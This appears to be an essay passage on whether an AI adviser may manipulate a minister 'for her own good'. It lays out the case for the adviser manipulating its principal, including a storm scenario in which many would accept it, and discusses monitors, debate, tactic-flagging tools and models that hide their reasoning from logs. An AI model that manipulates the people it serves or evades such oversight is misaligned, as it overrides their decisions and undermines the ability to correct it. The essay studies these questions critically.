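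Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, objects that Gibert brings in rights as she needs them. In one case Gibert discusses, Molly, who wants to date Tom, tells him truthfully that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men. Tom isn't tall, and Molly hopes he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says that Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer thinks it will be very hard to explain why people have that right but no right against manipulation. This dispute may matter less for an official adviser, because a government can give its ministers such a right in the adviser's terms of appointment.

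Greenspan's explanation seems the most useful here because it focuses on the adviser's role and doesn't require a settled theory of autonomy. The minister consulted the system to inform her judgment, and it used her trust to gain control over a decision that wasn't its to make. This would be true whether or not the city needed a barrier.

### The case for manipulating her

If the wrong is only pro tanto, the adviser can still argue that it was justified:

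1. If the minister refuses the barrier, a disaster will follow.
2. The adviser is right about this, and right that the barrier is worth its cost.
3. Honest argument has failed.
4. Manipulating the minister would get the barrier built.
5. Preventing the disaster outweighs the wrong of manipulating her.
6. So the adviser may manipulate her.

Most people would accept nearly the same argument from the interrogator about the bomb, but the minister's case differs from the interrogator's at almost every step.

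The terrorist's bomb will explode within hours, whereas the flood may not come for decades and the minister could still change her mind. Delaying the barrier by a year would add about four expected deaths. That is a serious loss, but ministers make many decisions with stakes that large, including ones about road junctions and ambulance stations. If four expected deaths were enough to justify manipulation, the adviser could manipulate her nearly every week. Noggle worries that even if no single nudge changes what people want, many together might. A minister whose adviser steered her on fifty such decisions could end up with the adviser's priorities in place of her own.

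**Is the adviser right?** It may be sure that it is, but the minister's refusal should make it less sure. Suppose that its recommendations are right 90% of the time. When it is right, honest argument convinces her 80% of the time, and when it is wrong, 30% of the time. The cases in which it might want to manipulate her are the ones where honest argument failed. Among those, the chance that it is right is:

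(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%

An adviser with an excellent overall record is therefore much less reliable in the cases where it would be tempted to manipulate. It could answer that it is still 90% sure after allowing for the official's refusal. That may be true, but other people can't see its reasoning and can judge it only by its record.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives a related reason for doubt. Manipulators replace other people's choices with their own, though as outsiders they probably lack important information. The adviser knows far more than the minister about storm surges, but she may know things it doesn't, for instance that her party will drop the project after the next election whatever she signs. Noggle reports a similar objection to nudges by Mark White, who asks how a nudger could know what each person's interests are. Thomas Nys and Bart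 Engelen reply that nudges are weak, so people who don't want what a nudge favours will resist it. That reply doesn't cover an adviser that can reliably predict which insult will move the minister.

One of Keith Dowding's conditions for honest persuasion is that a persuader must aim to learn the truth together with the listener, or to reach a real agreement, and must be willing to change his own mind. Once the adviser starts exploiting the minister's dread, it treats her objections as obstacles and is less likely to notice if one of them is correct.

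Other people find it even harder to know that the adviser is right, because an honest adviser, a mistaken one and one designed to favour construction companies would all give the same defence. When the terrorist talks, the police find the bomb and learn within hours that the interrogator was right. But if the city builds the barrier and no great surge comes for fifty years, nobody may ever learn whether it was needed.

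If the adviser can prove its case to independent engineers, it can ask them to speak to the minister, or to the prime minister if she won't listen, so it has much less need to manipulate anyone. If it can't convince independent experts either, nobody has a good reason to let it act on its own certainty.

Permission to manipulate officials only in emergencies would also apply to every copy of the system. If the system advises 5,000 officials and each year wrongly concludes about one in a thousand that only manipulation can prevent a disaster, it will manipulate five officials a year without justification. If a genuine emergency of this kind occurs in one of those offices every two years, the system will manipulate ten officials by mistake for each one it manipulates with good reason. These mistakes can also kill people, for example when three billion that hospitals could have used is spent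 on a useless barrier, so preventing one catastrophe may not justify ten of them.

Finally, the adviser has to be right about values as well as floods, and no engineer can check that.

**Has honest argument failed?** The interrogator has run out of time, but the adviser has made its case only once, to a minister it talks to every day. It could still ask her what would change her mind, have her own staff check the few figures that matter, or propose a higher embankment at a third of the price. The more capable the adviser is, the more ways it should be able to find to argue honestly, so it has less excuse than a human adviser for giving up. The minister may also have understood the argument and disagreed with it, as rational persuasion allows her to do.

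Manipulation might get the official's signature, though Gemini didn't reliably change more minds when Google DeepMind's researchers told it to use manipulative tactics. But the barrier takes years to build and needs money in every budget, so she has plenty of time to discover the manipulation and cancel the project. She may then stop trusting the adviser about everything else. Suppose the barrier would save four lives a year, and the adviser's honest work on other subjects saves ten. If discovery would lead her to abandon both the barrier and the adviser, manipulating her does more harm than good once the chance of discovery is above 4/14, or about 29%.

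If everything else in the argument were true, preventing the disaster would probably outweigh the wrong of manipulating the official, but Parmer's reply to Gibert shows that the official might still be owed an apology. Gibert describes a police negotiator who gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. She thinks the negotiator did nothing wrong, not even pro tanto, because nobody owes the hostage taker an apology. Parmer answers that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, though locking someone up is normally a grave wrong. He forfeited his claim against such treatment by taking hostages. Someone who breaks a promise to save many lives still owes an apology to the person they let down, because that person has forfeited nothing.

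The terrorist with the bomb has presumably forfeited her claim too, but the minister has only listened to advice and rejected it. Even if the barrier justified manipulating the minister, the adviser would still owe her an apology, which requires telling her what it did. If it tells her on the day she signs, she may cancel the contract. If it waits until the barrier is finished, it has to deceive her for years, which makes the original wrong worse.

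### What changes because she is a minister

Benevolent manipulation usually means manipulating someone for her own good, but the barrier is meant to protect the people who live behind the embankment. This strengthens the adviser's case in some ways. The minister's personal autonomy covers how she runs her own life, not flood defence. *Evaluating Manipulation* objects to displacing the choices of people whose own lives are directly at stake. Here, those people are the residents, who might be grateful to the adviser.

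The minister also has duties that a private person lacks. A man may ignore warnings that his own cellar will flood, but a minister responsible for a city has to take flood warnings seriously. If she refused to open the hydrology report, it would be hard for her to complain that somebody had interfered with her deliberation.

The official is also more powerful than the adviser in most formal respects. She can sign the contract, while the adviser can't vote, speak in parliament or resign in protest. Greenspan allows that manipulation may be justified when it makes up for existing unfair terms. A subordinate whose boss dismisses all her suggestions might reasonably let him think a good idea was his own.

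But manipulating an official can wrong more people than manipulating a private person. Noggle explains that manipulation threatens the basis of democracy, because a government is supposed to get its authority from citizens' independent choices. Assef Sharon, whom he quotes, says that manipulated voters don't really make judgments, since they "express no independent will". These arguments are about voters, but they seem to apply to the people voters put in charge. If the minister's signature expresses the adviser's will, the public gets a decision from a system it never chose and can't vote out. At the next election, voters will hold her responsible for a judgment that wasn't fully hers. Some residents would be grateful for the barrier, but patients who lost a hospital could reasonably ask who made the decision.

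The minister's duty to heed evidence doesn't justify manipulating her either. It is a reason to show her the evidence again, more clearly, and to complain to the prime minister if she won't look at it. A minister who spends several billion because she dreads a word in a newspaper isn't heeding evidence, even if the money goes to the right project, so the adviser would be causing the failure it blames her for.

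The adviser's lack of formal power does not seem unfair either, since an elected government gave the minister authority over the budget and nobody elected the adviser. Given the capability gap, the adviser may well be the stronger party in their private conversations. Greenspan's allowance fits a resident much better. For example, a woman whose street flooded last time might write to the ministry for six years without an answer, then exaggerate how badly her children sleep when she finally gets two minutes with the minister. She is manipulating an official too, but she bears the risk herself and has almost no other way to get a hearing.

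Parmer accepts that conventions can make manipulation permissible in competitive settings, much as boxing makes it permissible to knock someone out. A minister may well have to put up with some manipulation from the opposition and from lobbyists. But a boxer who agrees to let his opponent hit him hasn't agreed to let his trainer do it. Likewise, the minister's adviser can't defend manipulating her as part of politics, because the adviser is supposed to be on her side.

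### The night of a storm

The adviser's case for manipulating the official is much stronger if the danger is immediate. Suppose it is ten in the evening and a storm surge is due to reach the city at four in the morning. Only the minister can order an evacuation, and she hesitates because the last two warnings were false alarms. Gauges at sea and the chief hydrologist both confirm the forecast. The adviser has explained the danger to her twice, and it is confident that writing "They will call you a ditherer again" would make her give the order at once.

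Many people would say that the adviser should write the sentence, because the disaster is near and independently confirmed, and there is little time for honest argument. The minister hasn't forfeited her right to honest treatment, so the adviser would still owe her an apology. It could tell her everything the next morning, when the residents would be safe and it would have no reason to keep hiding what it did.

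Even so, the hydrologist could telephone the minister and tell her in his own words that he is frightened, or he could wake the prime minister. The adviser needs to manipulate her only if nobody else can change her mind or give the order in her place. A government could make that situation much less likely by deciding, before the storm season, who may order an evacuation when the minister won't.

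## Tests and rules for telling the two apart

A government can also decide before the storm season how its officials will recognise manipulation. Four simple tests would be a start, and none of them requires a settled definition:

- **Disclosure: would the influence survive if the minister knew about it?** The adviser attaches a note to each briefing explaining why it included each part and what effect it expected. The minister reads both and says whether her view has changed.
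- **Later endorsement: would she approve on reflection?** Some weeks later, when she is rested and has all the facts, her staff ask whether she approves of how the adviser influenced her. They ask about the method, not about whether she still likes the barrier.
- **Reversal: would the technique work as well for the opposite conclusion?** A copy of the adviser uses the same technique to argue the other way, and officials who don't know the subject read one version or the other.
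- **Sincerity: does the adviser itself accept the reason it gives?** Her staff delete a fact from the adviser's files, ask a fresh copy for its recommendation, and see whether its confidence drops.

The sincerity test is easier to run on an AI system than on a person, since nobody can make a civil servant forget a fact. But if several facts each support the barrier strongly, deleting one may change little, so the staff would also have to delete them in groups.

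Suppose the adviser sends the minister a one-page briefing that combines several techniques from earlier variants of the case. The likely results are:

| Part of the briefing | Disclosure | Later endorsement | Reversal | Sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record surge was 5.1 metres and the embankment is four metres high | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A photograph of the last flood, with the yearly risk printed underneath | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
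| "We have already spent forty million on surveys" | Uncertain | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| "A decisive minister would sign today" | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| No mention of the river's falling average level | Uncertain | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The tests agree only about the measurements and the remark about decisiveness. The photograph fails the reversal test because a picture of a patient on a hospital trolley would work just as well for the other side. The minister might still hate to waste the forty million after learning why the adviser mentioned it. The omission passes the sincerity test because the adviser thinks the river's average level is irrelevant.

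### Telling people about the influence

Manipulation can pass the disclosure test if it works even on people who understand it. A minister may know that her adviser mentioned a town with a one-in-ten flood risk only to push up her estimate, and her estimate may still go up.

An honest influence can also fail. Suppose the minister panics easily, so the adviser explains a surge forecast in an unusually calm tone, which lets her follow it. If it told her, "I'm writing calmly because you panic", she might start to panic. The tone helped her weigh the reasons, but only while she didn't notice it. (The hidden-influence view would call this manipulation, which seems harsh.)

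Experiments suggest that disclosure often makes little difference. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating what medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. The form had a default choice, which influenced people's answers even though the researchers told them about it, either before they chose or afterwards with a chance to change their answers.

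Labels on AI-written text have a similar record. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Some participants read that an AI model had written the message, others read that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far opinions moved.

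This result is hard to interpret as a test of manipulation, because if the messages contained good arguments, people were right to keep believing them after learning who wrote them. Carrella and colleagues' finding about microtargeted advertisements is more worrying, because their warnings described the technique itself and still didn't help.

A more detailed disclosure had a much larger effect. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that names the manipulative tactics in a chatbot's replies, highlights the relevant words and explains what hidden incentive the tactics might serve. They had 488 people seek advice from a language model pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Those with the interface moved 78% less towards that objective than those without it.

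But every participant was talking to a manipulative system, so the experiment can't show how the interface would affect conversations with an honest one. People who used the interface also rated the system as less ethical and less reliable. They may have recognized particular tactics or just stopped listening. Smith and colleagues also cite earlier research in which disclosure backfired, for instance by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. A minister might feel this pressure if refusing her adviser's recommendation would look like accusing it of bias.

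The studies differ too much for a firm comparison, but they give some reason to prefer a specific explanation, given while the adviser is using the tactic, over a general warning at the top of a memo.

### Approval that the adviser produced

The main weakness of the endorsement test is that the adviser may have produced the approval that the test relies on. Suppose it spends two years teaching the minister to think of caution as cowardice, then shames her into signing. When her staff ask a month later, she says she needed the push. She means it, but she is judging the adviser by standards it gave her. Even without such a plan, people who have defended a decision in public may be reluctant to admit that someone tricked them into it.

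If manipulation is good at winning approval, the test can even point the wrong way. Suppose honest advice wins later approval 80% of the time and skilled manipulation wins it 90% of the time. If the minister's staff think there is an even chance that the adviser was honest, her approval should make them slightly *less* confident:

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.40 / 0.85 ≈ 47%

Before the minister first uses the adviser, it would help if she wrote down which kinds of influence she accepts. Her staff could also ask a colleague who has never used it which kinds are acceptable. They should ask before anyone knows how the decision turned out, because a flood the following winter would make almost any method of influence look wise.

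The test can also condemn honest advice. Suppose the adviser shows the minister that her railway scheme rests on an arithmetic error. She drops the scheme, loses her seat as a result, and ten years later still wishes the adviser had not told her.

Sometimes nobody can ask for approval. Sunstein recalls his mother telling his father that hospital tests had found nothing serious, when he had a brain tumour and about a year to live. Sunstein says he doesn't know whether she was wrong. She could guess whether her husband would have approved, but she couldn't ask him without ending the deception. An adviser that relies on its own prediction of whether the minister would approve is in much the same position, and it has an interest in predicting that she would.

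### Swapping the conclusion or the facts

Officials can run the reversal test by keeping the facts and reversing the conclusion, or by keeping the conclusion and changing the facts. The two versions sometimes give different results.

Suppose the minister's mother drowned in a flood forty years ago, and the adviser mentions her. Mentioning her would not help promote hospitals, so the appeal passes the first version of the test. But it would work just as well if the city stood on a hill, so it fails the second. The second version is usually more informative because it checks whether the technique is truth-sensitive. The photograph in the briefing does better on the second version, since the risk printed underneath would be lower for a safer city.

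A tactic can pass both versions and still be manipulative. Suppose the minister has misread the same flood table three times, underestimating the danger each time, and the adviser lists all three mistakes at the top of its briefing. It couldn't do this to a minister who had read the table correctly, and the mistakes don't support the case for the hospitals. Correcting the mistakes is fair, but the adviser is using them to make her doubt her judgment about everything else.

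Clear writing, though, fails both versions, because a good writer can explain either side well, with true claims or false ones. But nobody would want the adviser to write badly for that reason.

### Whether the adviser accepts its own reasons

An adviser can pass the sincerity test and still manipulate someone, for example by leaving out the falling river level. An honest adviser can fail the test if the minister asks for the best case against the barrier and the adviser gives arguments it rejects.

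Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, handles such requests by distinguishing sincere assertions from performative ones. A *sincere* assertion is a genuine first-person claim that something is true. A *performative* assertion is one that both sides know isn't a direct expression of the speaker's views, as in a persuasive essay that the user asked for. Only sincere assertions have to meet the honesty rules. This is a sensible repair to the sincerity test, provided the reader knows which kind of assertion she is getting. The minister wouldn't know if her chief of staff asked for a one-sided essay and passed it on to her as a briefing.

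Deleting facts also has a limit. If the adviser recommended the barrier for a reason that isn't in its files, it would keep recommending it whatever her staff deleted. A recommendation that never changed would at least be a good reason to investigate.

### What AI companies have written down

Anthropic allows Claude to change people's beliefs and actions only by sharing evidence, providing demonstrations, giving well-reasoned arguments, and appealing to emotions or self-interest in ways that are "accurate and relevant". Claude may not use bribery or exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. It also may not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis, which rules out praising the barrier while hiding the survey that shows the city is safe.

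The document defines manipulation as influencing people by illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency". That is the bypassing account, but the rule about biases is closer to the trickery account. That rule would cover the reminder about the forty million, which makes the minister reason badly without stopping her from reasoning. Anthropic also offers a rule of thumb that combines the disclosure and endorsement tests. It is a warning sign if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence her, or expects her to be upset if she finds out. Both tests' weaknesses matter less here, because a warning sign doesn't have to be right every time.

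Anthropic wrote the rules for its general-access models, so they would cover advice to a minister from an ordinary Claude model. Anthropic says that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit the rules, so a ministry that commissioned its own version would have to ask which rules applied. The honesty rules cover only what Claude itself asserts. If an aide asked it to draft a memo shaming the minister into signing, the separate rules about avoiding harm would apply.

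The legal scholar Yuval Shany says that Claude's constitution avoids hard questions, such as how Claude's loyalty to Anthropic might conflict with its commitment to an environment in which people can trust AI systems (excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). That question would arise if a minister asked Claude whether to regulate Anthropic.

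OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which organises it around five values. One is human agency, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, addressed influence more directly, saying that models should avoid steering users with an agenda. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

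A rule against steering people with an agenda fits the hidden-intentions account best. It suits an adviser that quietly campaigns for the barrier while claiming to be neutral. It seems less suited to an adviser that openly nags the minister after she has asked it to promote flood defences.

OpenAI's most specific protection is its rule on objectivity. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask a model to adopt a perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks the person wants to hear it. This should stop an adviser from drifting towards the minister's preference for hospitals.

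Requiring explicit instructions protects the minister less well from whoever set up the adviser. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that this requirement keeps a change of perspective "transparent and legible", but it may be transparent only to the person who wrote the instruction. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec notes that users may not know about developers' instructions and may have different goals from the developers (OpenAI, 2025). If a contractor had told the ministry's system to favour construction projects, the instruction would be explicit, but the minister might never see it.

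Anthropic partly addresses this. A business that builds on Claude can keep its instructions confidential, but Claude should admit they exist if asked. A minister could therefore ask her AI adviser whether it has confidential instructions and then ask the contractor what they are.

In the same 2025 version, OpenAI promised not to allow anyone to use its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. That promise covered all deployments, which would include one in a ministry. By contrast, OpenAI's promise never to use its own behind-the-scenes instructions to compromise objectivity covers only products it runs itself, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully behave as the current document describes.

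Google DeepMind's rule is different because it concerns what a model is able to do. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model's manipulative abilities to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and would be likely to cause severe harm by doing so. Models that reach the threshold require extra safeguards.

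The threshold depends mostly on how much a model can change people and how much damage follows, so applying it requires little agreement about what manipulation is. A system that could sway officials across a whole government might reach it. But the threshold doesn't help a minister judge whether a particular memo was fair, and a weaker model could manipulate her every day without coming close to it.

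### The European ban and a proposed right

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025. Its ban on manipulation has four main parts, and a practice must meet all of them:

1. The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
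3. She makes a decision that she wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to her or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban draws on several accounts of manipulation. Subliminal techniques bypass reasoning, while deceptive ones are trickery. The effect is enough for the second part, so nobody has to prove what the adviser was trying to achieve, though lawyers could still dispute the word "purposefully" in the first part.

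The Act can apply to public bodies, so it could cover an adviser to a minister in an EU country. The fourth part, significant harm, is difficult to apply here. If the adviser shames her into funding a barrier that the city needs, there may be no significant harm, and then the manipulation is legal. If the barrier is useless and the money would have saved hospital patients, harm to the patients could count. Whether the adviser broke the law would therefore depend on whether the city needs the barrier, which is what the minister and the adviser disagree about. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it might not cover a general's adviser.

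A separate ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It therefore doesn't cover exploiting a minister's fear of being called indecisive.

The European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on the ban treat persuasion as lawful, rather than manipulative, if it is transparent and respects people's autonomy. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it should give people relevant and accurate information and leave them able to evaluate it. This is close to a disclosure test with an added accuracy requirement. An adviser that openly nagged the minister with accurate figures might satisfy most of it.

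In *Manipulation as Theft*, Sunstein argues for something broader, a moral right not to be manipulated, which holds against governments as well as companies. He is more cautious about a general legal right, because it could be vague and cover too much, and he suggests that legislators begin by banning particular practices. One candidate might be a practice he gives as an example of possible manipulation, in which a hotel advertises rooms at $200 a night and doesn't mention another $90 in compulsory fees.

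Sunstein argues that some manipulators are thieves because, like liars and deceivers, they often try to take people's money, time, votes or sympathy without consent. This is mainly a version of the trickery account, and it fits customers better than ministers. When the adviser manipulates a minister into funding a barrier, it takes her authority to decide for the public, which is more like a vote than her own money. A legislator who began by regulating hidden fees would probably not get to this kind of manipulation for some time, so a government that wants protection sooner would have to write it into the adviser's contract.

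### A rival adviser

Any test that the adviser runs on itself depends on the adviser's honesty. One alternative is to give the minister a second AI system that argues against the first. AI researchers call this *debate*. They hope it will let people judge systems more capable than themselves, because a person may be able to recognize a flaw that one system points out in the other's argument, even if she couldn't have found it herself.

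Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models argue for opposing answers to questions about a story (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). The judges couldn't read the story, but they could see which of the debaters' quotations from it were genuine. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges scored 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging because a single adviser can be more dangerous when it is more persuasive.

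*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), reported weaker results for debate. Debate beat advice from a single system whose side the researchers had picked at random. But it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could read something the judge couldn't. On other tasks the results were mixed. Both studies are from 2024, and today's systems are much more capable, so the results don't show how debate would work with a larger gap in ability between debaters and judge.

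A rival could help even against the invented super-persuasive adviser, which convinced the minister of truths 95% of the time and of falsehoods 90% of the time. If a rival exposes the flaw in a false argument 70% of the time and wrongly talks her out of a true one 10% of the time, the adviser's success rates fall to about 86% for truths and 27% for falsehoods. If she is still convinced after hearing both, her confidence that the claim is true should rise from 50% to about 76%, compared with 51% without the rival.

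That gain disappears if the two systems have the same blind spots, as two copies from one company might, so the minister's office should probably buy the rival from a different supplier. The rival can also manipulate her, and if both systems play on her fears, she may end up frightened of both options. The rival can make sure she hears the other side of the argument about how to weigh hospital patients against future flood victims, but it can't prove either side wrong.

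### Tools that flag tactics

A tool like DISARM would be cheaper than a rival and could check every message. An early version looked for 17 tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority, and grouped them into emotional, cognitive and social pressure. In 12 interviews that Smith and colleagues held while designing it, people liked short tags under the suspicious messages. One said they'd had "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". The interviewees rarely used a side panel that listed every tactic found so far and were overwhelmed by the amount of information in it, so a busy minister would presumably ignore it too.

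False alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose 1% of the adviser's replies are manipulative, and the tool flags 90% of those but also 5% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 replies, it would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag about 50, so roughly 85% of its warnings would be mistaken. The minister would soon learn to dismiss them. The tool would be more useful to a staff member with time to read each flagged reply and decide whether the tactic mattered.

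Such a tool is also bad at catching omissions. It can highlight the sentence about a decisive minister, but not a river level that the adviser never mentioned. If developers trained the adviser to avoid setting off the tool, it might learn tactics that the tool doesn't detect.

### Logs that other people can read

With a log of everything the adviser tells everyone in the government, officials could find patterns that no single message shows. They might find that the adviser told the finance minister about the cost of flooding but not about the wetland, or that it brought up the barrier after ten at night 30 times out of 40. They could also run the reversal test on past briefings, or check what information the adviser had about the contractor's deadline three weeks before it told the minister.

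However, somebody has to read the log. If one message in 200 is manipulative, an auditor who reads 100 at random has about a 39% chance of seeing one, and she would have to read about 460 for a 90% chance. She could do better by reading the messages sent just before large decisions, since an adviser would have most reason to slant those.

Many AI systems also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a log could include that. Anthropic wants Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour. But Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that models often leave out what influenced them. The researchers slipped hints into questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. These are older models, and newer ones may be more or less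 candid. It would be important if an auditor found a plan to frighten the minister in the log, but a model could have such a plan without writing it down.

Openness has a drawback for the minister as well. If the opposition could read her conversations the next day, she might stop asking basic questions or admitting her doubts about the barrier, and the adviser's advice would get worse. A government could let an independent auditor read everything immediately but wait some years before releasing the log to parliament. The adviser would then be writing every message for a possible outside reader, and the minister could still admit that she doesn't understand the flood table.
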